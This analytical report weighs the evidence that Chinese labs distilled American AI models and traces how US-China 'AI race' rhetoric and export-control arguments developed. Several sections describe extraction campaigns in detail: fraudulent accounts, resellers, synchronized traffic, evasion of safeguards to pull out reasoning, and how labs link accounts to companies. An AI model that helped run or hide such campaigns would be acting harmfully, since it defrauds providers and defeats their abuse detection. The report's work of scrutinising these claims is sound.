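The law on training is still unsettled. Another California judge found that Meta's use of authors' books was fair use, and the authors asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings, as Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. But authors are in a stronger position than the labs because they own the copyright in their books, while a lab probably owns none in its model's answers.

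Under the rule from the June 2025 decision, learning from a text may be lawful, but the learner must obtain the text honestly. A lab that applies this rule to itself can complain about distillation without hypocrisy. By this standard, Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts is fair, as was the authors' complaint about pirated books. A rule that let labs learn from everyone's writing but forbade others to learn from their models' outputs would be much harder to defend. Sokhansanj warns that new legal rights over model outputs would have that effect and would concentrate AI development in fewer companies.

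## The evidence that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies copied American models

American companies and officials have accused six Chinese developers by name of distilling American models. There is fairly good public evidence that people at several of these developers collected the American models' answers in bulk. There is less evidence that particular Chinese models learned from those answers, and very little that they depended on them. Accusers often treat evidence of collection as if it showed dependence, while the accused tend to deny dependence without addressing collection.

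### How a lab ties accounts to a company

A lab sees accounts and requests, so before accusing a competitor it has to show that many accounts belong to one operator and identify that operator. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical lab, finds 400 accounts sending slight variations of one programming question. Some share a payment card, and all of them stop sending requests at the same times. These patterns suggest a single operator but don't identify it. A network address registered to a rival's office would, but anyone who buys through a reseller shows up under the reseller's address. Larkfield would then check the request metadata, the information sent with each question, such as the time, the software used and account details. An account in the name of the rival's head of research would be a good lead.

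Anthropic described evidence of this kind in its accusation of February 2026. It said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical, synchronized patterns of traffic, and that metadata led it to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot AI, it said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. It says it detected that campaign before the resulting model came out, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

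If Anthropic has described its records accurately, these links are unlikely to be coincidences. A person buying Claude's answers would have little obvious reason to impersonate a Moonshot executive. The purpose of the accounts is harder to establish, because a researcher who uses Claude to fix their own code leaves much the same metadata as one who is gathering training data. Anthropic distinguishes the two by what the prompts contain. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill don't look like ordinary work. DeepSeek's accounts also allegedly asked for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, which a Chinese chatbot developer could use to teach its model to avoid banned subjects.

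Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its post "to make the evidence available", but the post gives conclusions, totals and one prompt similar to those it had seen, and leaves out the logs, addresses and payment records. Anthropic has decent reasons to withhold these, including customers' privacy and the risk of showing distillers how it detected them. Still, outsiders can't tell how often it linked an account to the wrong company, or how it separated a lab's requests from those of a reseller's other customers. Anthropic says one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the two kinds of requests. An independent auditor could check both points confidentially, but no accuser is known to have published such an audit.

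Even perfect attribution would show only what the Chinese company received. The record of what it did next is on its own computers.

In the table, "strong" would mean that someone independent had examined the records and published a conclusion. None of the accusations reaches that level.

| Date | Accuser and accused | Public evidence of collecting answers | Public evidence of training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
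| January 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft against DeepSeek | Moderate: two companies, one observation of large data flows | Weak |
| April 2025 | House committee against DeepSeek | Moderate: more detail, much of it from OpenAI | Weak |
| February 2026 | OpenAI against DeepSeek | Moderate: a memo to Congress | Weak |
| February 2026 | Google, with no Chinese company named | Good that someone tried, none on who | None |
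| February 2026 | Anthropic against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Fairly strong: volumes, methods and links to named companies' staff | Moderate for MiniMax, weaker for the others |
| June 2026 | Anthropic against Alibaba | Moderate: exact dates and totals, little on method | Weak |
| July 2026 | White House against Moonshot AI | Weak: an official's statement | None when officials made the claim |
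| September 2026 | Three US agencies against six companies | Moderate: lists of models, no records | Asserted, with a mistake in the dates |

### The case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Almost immediately, OpenAI and Microsoft accused it of training the model on data taken from their own models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The main evidence was that in 2024 Microsoft saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. This suggests that DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI's models, but neither company published the account records or showed that any of the data was used to train R1.

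Three months later, the House Select Committee on the CCP went further, writing in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful" distillation to create its model. According to Taipei Times (2025), the committee alleged that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases and a "sophisticated network of international banking channels" to get into American chatbots. In testimony the committee cited, OpenAI said DeepSeek had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models and speed up R1's development. OpenAI also thought DeepSeek had probably used open-source models, which would not have required false accounts.

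The committee may have seen records that it didn't publish. But OpenAI, the complainant, supplied much of the evidence the committee cited, so the report is only limited confirmation of OpenAI's allegations. A year later Mahmood quoted the "highly likely" finding back to the same committee and said that independent reporting had corroborated it. Such repetition makes the evidence look broader than it is. Microsoft's observation counts for more than the committee's endorsement because Microsoft was a second source with its own access, even though it was also OpenAI's largest backer.

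In a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs while training R1's successor. It also said it had detected new methods of hiding the activity, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter in private for about a year. The memo is evidence that OpenAI was still suspicious, which would be odd if its investigators had found an innocent explanation. OpenAI was also competing with cheap Chinese models when it sent the memo to Congress.

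DeepSeek's fullest reply came in Nature, which published its peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025. Nature reported that DeepSeek's researchers had told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The paper says that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's answers in the last phase of pretraining, though the web data it used contained many of them. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature that he could not be completely sure of DeepSeek's account, but he thought other labs' success with its training method suggested that the method worked without OpenAI's examples.

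DeepSeek's account is a substantive response to the claim that R1 was a copy of OpenAI's reasoning model, but it does not rule out distillation. A company could truthfully say all of it and still have used an American model to grade answers or write ordinary chat data. The paper also does not cover the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleged in 2026, since it describes how DeepSeek built a model released a year earlier.

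### Google's queries and Anthropic's totals

Google disclosed its own case in the same month as OpenAI's memo. Lawfare reported that the case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, Google's main model. Google's post blamed such attempts on companies and researchers around the world and did not name a Chinese lab. The disclosure is evidence that people try to extract models' abilities at scale, though it is often cited as evidence of more than that.

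Anthropic's much larger totals may include exchanges that were not distillation. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, but the US agencies later said that MiniMax also used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve code for its own software. That use breaks Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but it is distillation only if MiniMax then trained on the results. Anthropic's post does not divide the 13 million between the two uses.

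Officials took up the accusations in April. A White House memo made them in general terms, and the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may have relied on the same evidence.

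In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign larger than the other three combined. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* cites a letter to two senators that describes more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The operators were allegedly affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Alibaba had no comment.

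The total works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 for each account. A programmer can easily send 26 requests in a day. The true rate per active account was probably higher, because Anthropic bans accounts and new ones replace them. Even so, thousands of Alibaba engineers using Claude for their jobs through a reseller could produce that volume. The case against Alibaba therefore depends on what the accounts asked, and Anthropic has published much less about that than it did for the three companies in February. It said only that the requests targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task in many steps, and engineers would want help with both.

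Anthropic had business reasons to press its accusation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the letter asked for penalties on distillers and clearer permission for American labs to share information. These interests are a reason to check the logs, but a poor reason to assume that Anthropic invented them, since a false statement to senators about a large listed company would carry serious legal risks.

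### Kimi K3 and the fifteen days

The dispute over Moonshot's model Kimi K3 is the clearest example of the two sides failing to address each other's arguments. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July 2026. Within days it became the first model with downloadable weights to top a public ranking for coding the visible part of websites. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Jacob Helberg of the State Department called the alleged distillation "a heist". Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

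Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied in a post that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company would have had to train a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

Xian's dates leave out an earlier period when Fable 5 was available. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the model was in service until 12 June, when the US government restricted it and Anthropic switched it off, two days after the letter about Alibaba. The July date seems to be when it returned to service. Anyone with access in early June could have begun collecting answers at least five weeks before K3's release.

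Fifteen days might still have been enough, because distilled answers mostly go into fine-tuning at the end of training, so Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers to a nearly finished model. If K3's pretraining used 20 trillion tokens, a figure a Moonshot executive mentioned, a fine-tuning set as large as R1's would be less than one four-thousandth of that. The timing makes it very unlikely that K3's general ability came from Fable 5, but it is little evidence either way on whether Fable's answers improved K3's programming.

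The executive, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. According to 李 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, Huang attributed its performance to Moonshot's own designs. These include a more efficient way for the model to handle long texts and a training method that, by Huang's account, gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others would from 40 trillion. Moonshot had published technical work on some of these designs in March, months before the accusation. The same report says that Dean Ball, who works for the competitor OpenAI and criticised K3 for other reasons, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

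Huang's answer doesn't rule out that some distilled data was used, since a company can invent a better training method and still train on another lab's answers. In September the agencies repeated that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, again without saying how much.

Because anyone can download K3, independent researchers could test whether it was trained on Fable's answers, which would not be possible with a closed model. Anthropic could give them the answers it believes Moonshot collected, along with similar Fable answers that nobody bought. If K3 was trained on the first set, it should usually assign those answers a higher probability than the second set. Such tests are unreliable for single passages but work better over thousands. A clear difference would be far better evidence than anything officials have published.

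### Dates that don't fit in the September advisory

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models each one used. According to CyberInsider's summary, Z.ai alone had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

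The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. It kept updating both, and the public release dates show how far those updates can explain the discrepancy.

| American models on the DeepSeek list | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek release they could plausibly have helped |
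|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
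| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions can explain why every model is on the list, if "R1 and V3" means two families of models rather than the two famous releases. The agencies seem to use names loosely elsewhere too. They say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so they probably mean an update to M2.

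Some of the models the advisory lists came out too late for the period it gives. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, which is late for "mid-2025", and Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, which is clearly too late. Unless DeepSeek had these models months before the public did, the advisory contains an error. Most likely the agencies gave the campaign too early an end date, or attached a list of everything DeepSeek had ever used to a sentence about its first year. The distillation could still have happened in either case. But checking the text against public release dates would have caught the error, and readers who can't see the underlying evidence have to judge it partly by how carefully the agencies handled public facts.

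The list also undermines the popular use of the advisory as evidence that R1 copied the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. It does not include o1. The only listed models available in time to help with the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington, were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. The list may be incomplete, and the agencies do say that DeepSeek used distilled data for the R1 released in early 2025, but they don't identify a reasoning model as the source.

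The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download and use. Developers can distil it on their own computers with OpenAI's permission, so it does not belong on a list of malicious extraction.

### Whether distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement. Earlier in 2026, commentators such as Toner had treated how much it contributed as an open question. The agencies base their claim on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns.

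The scale of the alleged copying can't by itself show that it was the core of the companies' strategy. The advisory's totals are "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", enough for fine-tuning but far too little for pretraining. The claim also depends on what the companies could have built without copying, and the evidence on that, though limited, mostly points against it. DeepSeek produced strong reasoning in R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, Lambert judged the DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic alleged to be too few to matter much, and Ball conceded the point about K3. American officials also say that Chinese companies trained their models on restricted Nvidia chips, which could explain some of the progress otherwise attributed to copying.

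The best evidence for the agencies' claim is the companies' own behaviour. By the American account, six developers kept distilling American models for as long as two years, despite bans and public accusations, and MiniMax redirected its traffic within a day of a new model's release. People don't usually take such trouble over something useless, so it is reasonable to conclude that these companies find distillation valuable, perhaps very valuable for programming and multi-step tasks. Their behaviour doesn't support the much stronger claim that distillation is "core".

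The agencies may know more than they published. The NSA collects foreign communications, and some details in the advisory would be hard to get from an American lab's logs, such as how the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they receive. The DeepSeek section lists abilities such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "Functional creation optimization", which read more like labels translated from somebody's internal files than an analyst's categories. If the agencies have such files, their claim about strategy may rest on much better evidence than scale. But that is a guess, and the public advisory doesn't give readers enough evidence to settle the question. The agencies' confidence should persuade a neutral reader somewhat because, unlike the labs, they don't sell a competing model, though they work for an administration that had already made the accusation twice.

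They also call DeepSeek's best-known number, the $5.6 million training cost, "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek had stated in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so people who took it for the full cost misread it.

Buying the data would barely have changed the total. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024, a set as large as R1's fine-tuning data would have cost about $43,000. The agencies' complaint makes more sense if "true cost" means what American labs spent on developing the abilities behind their models' answers. That spending was far larger, and every company avoids such costs when it learns from a competitor's product.

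### The replies from Beijing and the companies

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the K3 accusation on 27 July. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said the American accusations lacked "any actual evidence" or legal backing, applied a double standard and were classic hegemonic behaviour. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to have relied on distilling them, and that some already led the world. It attributed the models' progress to years of basic research and a combination of self-reliance and open cooperation.

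The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. It pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. It urged the United States to stop threatening sanctions, promised to take all necessary measures to defend China's interests, and asked for more dialogue on AI.

The ministry was largely right about the lack of published evidence in July. Its argument from timing has the same weakness as Xian's. Its point about world-leading models is better, because a company can't surpass the model it imitates by imitation alone, although a model that starts from distilled answers can still pull ahead in one area through its own reinforcement learning. In its statement, the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies rely on distillation, but it did not explicitly deny that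 any of them had collected answers from American models.

After the September advisory, the ministry also called the new allegations groundless. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. This time it put more weight on the argument that distillation is a neutral technique that models everywhere use to learn from one another. That argument defends the practice itself, which a government would have less need to do if it were sure its companies hadn't copied American models this way.

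Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet later that month, and Mao said the two countries should strengthen cooperation. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

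None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai seem to have given no detailed public reply at any point. Their silence is weak evidence that they distilled American models, because a lawyer would probably advise any company facing sanctions to say nothing, even one that hadn't. No new accusation against a named company seems to have followed by early December 2026.

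### Direction, awareness and benefit

People who say that "China" is copying American models may mean that Chinese officials order, fund or manage the campaigns, that officials only know about them, or that the state gains from them. The state can gain even if officials neither direct a campaign nor know about it, for instance if its army later uses a model that a private company improved by distillation.

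The agencies write "likely with Chinese government awareness" in one place and "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government" in another. Neither phrase implies that the government gave an order, as The Next Web also pointed out. The word "likely" weakens the claim further. If the agencies used it as American intelligence analysts are supposed to, it means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent.

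The advisory doesn't say which officials knew, or since when. The timing matters because the accusations became public. Any Chinese official who followed the news in February 2025 knew that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek, and by September 2026 ministries in Beijing were issuing statements on the subject. Knowing of an accusation is different from knowing that it is true, but a government that wanted to find out could have asked the companies. The claim that officials knew is therefore plausible but not very informative. It would be more serious if they had known in 2024, before anyone complained, but the advisory gives no sign of that.

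No public evidence shows that the Chinese government directed the alleged copying. Commercial motives can explain it, since all six companies compete for customers and each would want cheap, good training data whatever the government thought. The Chinese state has great power over its technology companies and could probably have stopped them. Its failure to do so gives it a kind of responsibility that American negotiators can fairly raise with Beijing, but does not mean it ran the operation.

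It is easier to argue that the Chinese state benefited from distillation than to measure how much. Anthropic warns that foreign labs can feed distilled abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company, which Alibaba is challenging in court, and Z.ai is on the Entity List for helping the military. Given these links, the state probably benefited to some extent if the companies' models improved, but nobody has publicly traced a distilled ability into a military system. Liu Wei, a researcher at a Beijing university, complained to the Global Times that Washington forcibly links corporate activity to the Chinese government and military. That objection is fair when a company's nationality is the only link, but weaker when the company has military customers.

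The distinction also shows how much these accusations differ from the crime of which a judge acquitted Linwei Ding. That crime depends on what the taker intended or knew, while the advisory's phrase concerns what the government knew about the takers. Either can exist without the other. For example, officials in Beijing could have watched every exchange even if no engineer at MiniMax meant to help them.

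## Whether the incidents changed how Americans and Chinese talk about an AI race

Americans described AI as a race with China long before the OpenAI breach, Linwei Ding's arrest or the accusations against DeepSeek. The incidents gave them new examples, and DeepSeek's R1 made China look like a more convincing competitor. But most of the best-known people who drew conclusions about the race from an incident already held those views, and no study seems to have measured whether the incidents changed other people's views. Chinese officials and scholars also treated the accusations as further evidence for an older complaint that Washington uses security as a pretext for holding China back.

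### Race talk before 2023

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence companies soon began citing it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects early examples. Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

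In 2017 Vladimir Putin made the best-known claim that coming first in AI is decisive, saying the leading nation would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, called that view commonplace in the world's capitals and criticised it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already warned that such rhetoric was spreading and could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

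Chip export controls, the main American policy for staying ahead of China, predate all the incidents that people now cite in their favour. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US government panel chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

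Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) made the best measurement of race language from this period in *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. In these they counted 1,702 uses, about one for every 74 articles, of a "Competition frame", which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The frame was more common than the three others they studied, which concerned killer robots, lost jobs and an economic gold rush. Its share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, fell and then levelled out, so the 728 uses in 2020 mostly reflect how much more journalists were writing about AI.

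These figures are a poor measure of talk about China. The search looked for "AI" within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle" and "rivalry", so it also counted contests between companies. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, accounted for 380 of the uses, more than a fifth. *Mainframes*, an earlier study by the same research centre, CSET, found that those in the United States who used the frame to urge action came mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

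### The breach at OpenAI and the Ding case

The 2023 breach at OpenAI could not have affected public talk of a race until the press reported it in July 2024. A month earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had published Situational Awareness, in which he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. He makes all three race claims: that China could catch up, that coming first is decisive and that America should build faster. He had learned of at least one security incident while at OpenAI, which may have strengthened his views.

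Officials said little about an AI race when they announced Ding's indictment in March 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* quotes six of them, and only Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, mentioned a race, saying that Ding had covertly worked for Chinese companies "seeking an edge in the AI technology race". The others spoke of national security, jobs and unfair competition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), department leaders had been warning for weeks about foreign adversaries' use of AI, so the indictment illustrated a message they were already giving.

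The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes four officials after the verdict in January 2026. One of them, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI, spoke of a "high-stakes race to dominate" AI. Officials' description of whom Ding had worked for changed more. In 2024 they had named companies based in China, but Rozhavsky said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". That went further than the verdict, since a thief can know that a government will benefit without acting on its behalf. Between the two statements, prosecutors had added the espionage charges and a new administration had taken office. Either could explain the stronger wording.

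In *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, repeated the claim that Ding had stolen for the Chinese government. He argued that Chinese companies could use what Ding took to make up for a shortage of advanced chips, and called for more espionage investigations and better enforcement of export controls. In Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, reporter Sam Sabin predicted similar cases as the United States and China compete "to dominate AI". Axios said Ding was accused of sharing the files with two Chinese companies, although prosecutors never showed that he had shared them with anybody.

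When Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, The Next Web pointed out that he had removed the part that made the case geopolitical. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. The department, the FBI and FDD do not seem to have publicly corrected the claim that Ding stole for China's government.

Officials did speak differently in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had accepted him. In the remarks quoted by China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), spokesperson Thomas Pigott talked about lost American jobs and investment but didn't mention espionage or a race. The acquittal may not explain this, because the sanctions law covers theft of trade secrets whether or not a foreign government is involved. The article,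 taken from Voice of America's Chinese service, still reported that a jury had convicted Ding of economic espionage, without mentioning the acquittal two months earlier.

### What people said about R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, caused much more talk of a race than either the breach or Ding's arrest. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Much of the press also treated the release as a story about geopolitical rivalry, according to CJR, a magazine about journalism. A year later, DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) still took the shock of R1 as its starting point.

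R1 alarmed investors and politicians mainly because of its quality and price. OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of copying only afterward. If anything, the accusations offered some reassurance, because a company that has to copy may be less formidable.

Several people who saw R1 as proof of a race had made similar claims before it. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after the inauguration that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement ran nearly a week before the stock market reacted to R1, so Wang presumably wrote it without the model in mind.

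Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 was released, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, later used R1 to defend that decision. Sacks said R1 showed "that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right, because the order hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. He was claiming that China was close and that America should go faster. R1 was good evidence that China was close, but it could not show that Biden's order had slowed anyone down.

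By the spring, both Republicans and Democrats were talking about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

### How both readings of R1 became arguments for export controls

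One could explain DeepSeek's R1 as the result of better training methods or of copying American models. Supporters of chip export controls have used both explanations, though the two seem to support different policies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relied on the first reading in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published shortly after R1's release. He took no position on the reports of distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training. He considered DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, the real achievement and praised its "genuine and impressive innovations". He thought R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with its reasoning model o1.

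But V3 was no cheaper than Amodei would have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Comparable American models were about a year old, and he judged V3 to be enough worse that a model of its quality would have cost about half as much to train. Together, these estimates imply a cost about eight times lower. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the final training run, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 was five to eight times cheaper, which is at or slightly below the trend.

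Amodei then argued that cheaper training makes chips more important, because companies spend more when each dollar of computing buys a better, more valuable model. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

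Amodei concluded that R1 made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", even though he considered the model roughly on trend. His reason was that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in costs. This is a reason to take Chinese competition more seriously, but it doesn't show that controls work. He had also argued for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 came out. Although he believes that rivals are close and that coming first may be decisive, he used R1 to argue for denying China chips, not for American companies to go faster.

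Others drew the opposite conclusion about export controls from the same reading. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently, while costing American chip companies sales. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

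Amodei replied that scarcity was not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because the company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a third to a half as many as he thought the big American labs had. This is a fair reply about DeepSeek in 2024, but it also means that we can learn little from R1 about how Chinese labs would fare under controls that really limited them.

Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended the controls on nearly the opposite grounds. In a debate that IT Brief New Zealand reported, she cited a complaint by DeepSeek's chief executive that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The complaint is evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, though it seems to conflict with Amodei's view that the company was not much more constrained than its American competitors. Both could be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for R1 but worried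 about getting enough for its successors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that both export controls and a shortage of capital limited Chinese labs. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas Microsoft had invested about $80 billion in 2025.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude and argued that rapid Chinese progress depended in significant part on American models. It wrote that people who did not know about distillation wrongly took this progress as a sign that innovation could defeat export controls. It added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls".

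Anthropic recommended the same policy that its chief executive, Amodei, had recommended a year earlier, but it gave a very different explanation for China's progress. The two explanations do not strictly contradict each other, because Amodei had written about V3 and R1 and left the question of distillation open, while the company was writing about three developers and had new evidence from its own accounts.

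The claim that distillation needs many advanced chips is the weakest part of Anthropic's argument. Collecting the answers uses Anthropic's computers, not those of the company copying them. Training on the answers takes roughly as much computing per token as pretraining does. Even at the highest estimate of the exchanges' length, one pass through everything the three companies allegedly collected would need less than 3 per cent of the computing used to pretrain V3. Chips matter much more for building the base model and for reinforcement learning. But a developer needs chips for those whether or not it copies anyone, which is already the ordinary argument for export controls.

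If chip controls are a good idea whether China innovates or copies, then finding out which it did doesn't help us decide whether to have them. This isn't an objection to the controls, since a policy can be sensible in both cases, but it means the distillation cases add little to the argument for them. That argument depends on whether the number of chips will decide who has the best AI and whether the controls can keep that number low in China. Evidence that Chinese labs had matched the best American models with far fewer chips and no copying would count strongly against it. There are commercial interests on both sides, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and Nvidia, which calls the controls "misguided", sells the chips.

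### Race talk in the accusations of 2026

The accusations of 2026 repeatedly used the phrase "industrial-scale". Anthropic described "industrial-scale campaigns" in February. In April, Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Three US agencies put "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" in the title of their advisory in September. Nine days later, the business magazine Kiplinger published Miley (2026), *The US Confronts China’s Industrial-Scale AI Theft*, with a summary about Chinese companies "stealing secrets". By then the phrase had lost the word "distillation", along with the distinction between buying a model's answers and taking confidential files. Complaints about Chinese intellectual property theft have long used the phrase, so the later speakers did not necessarily get it from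 Anthropic.

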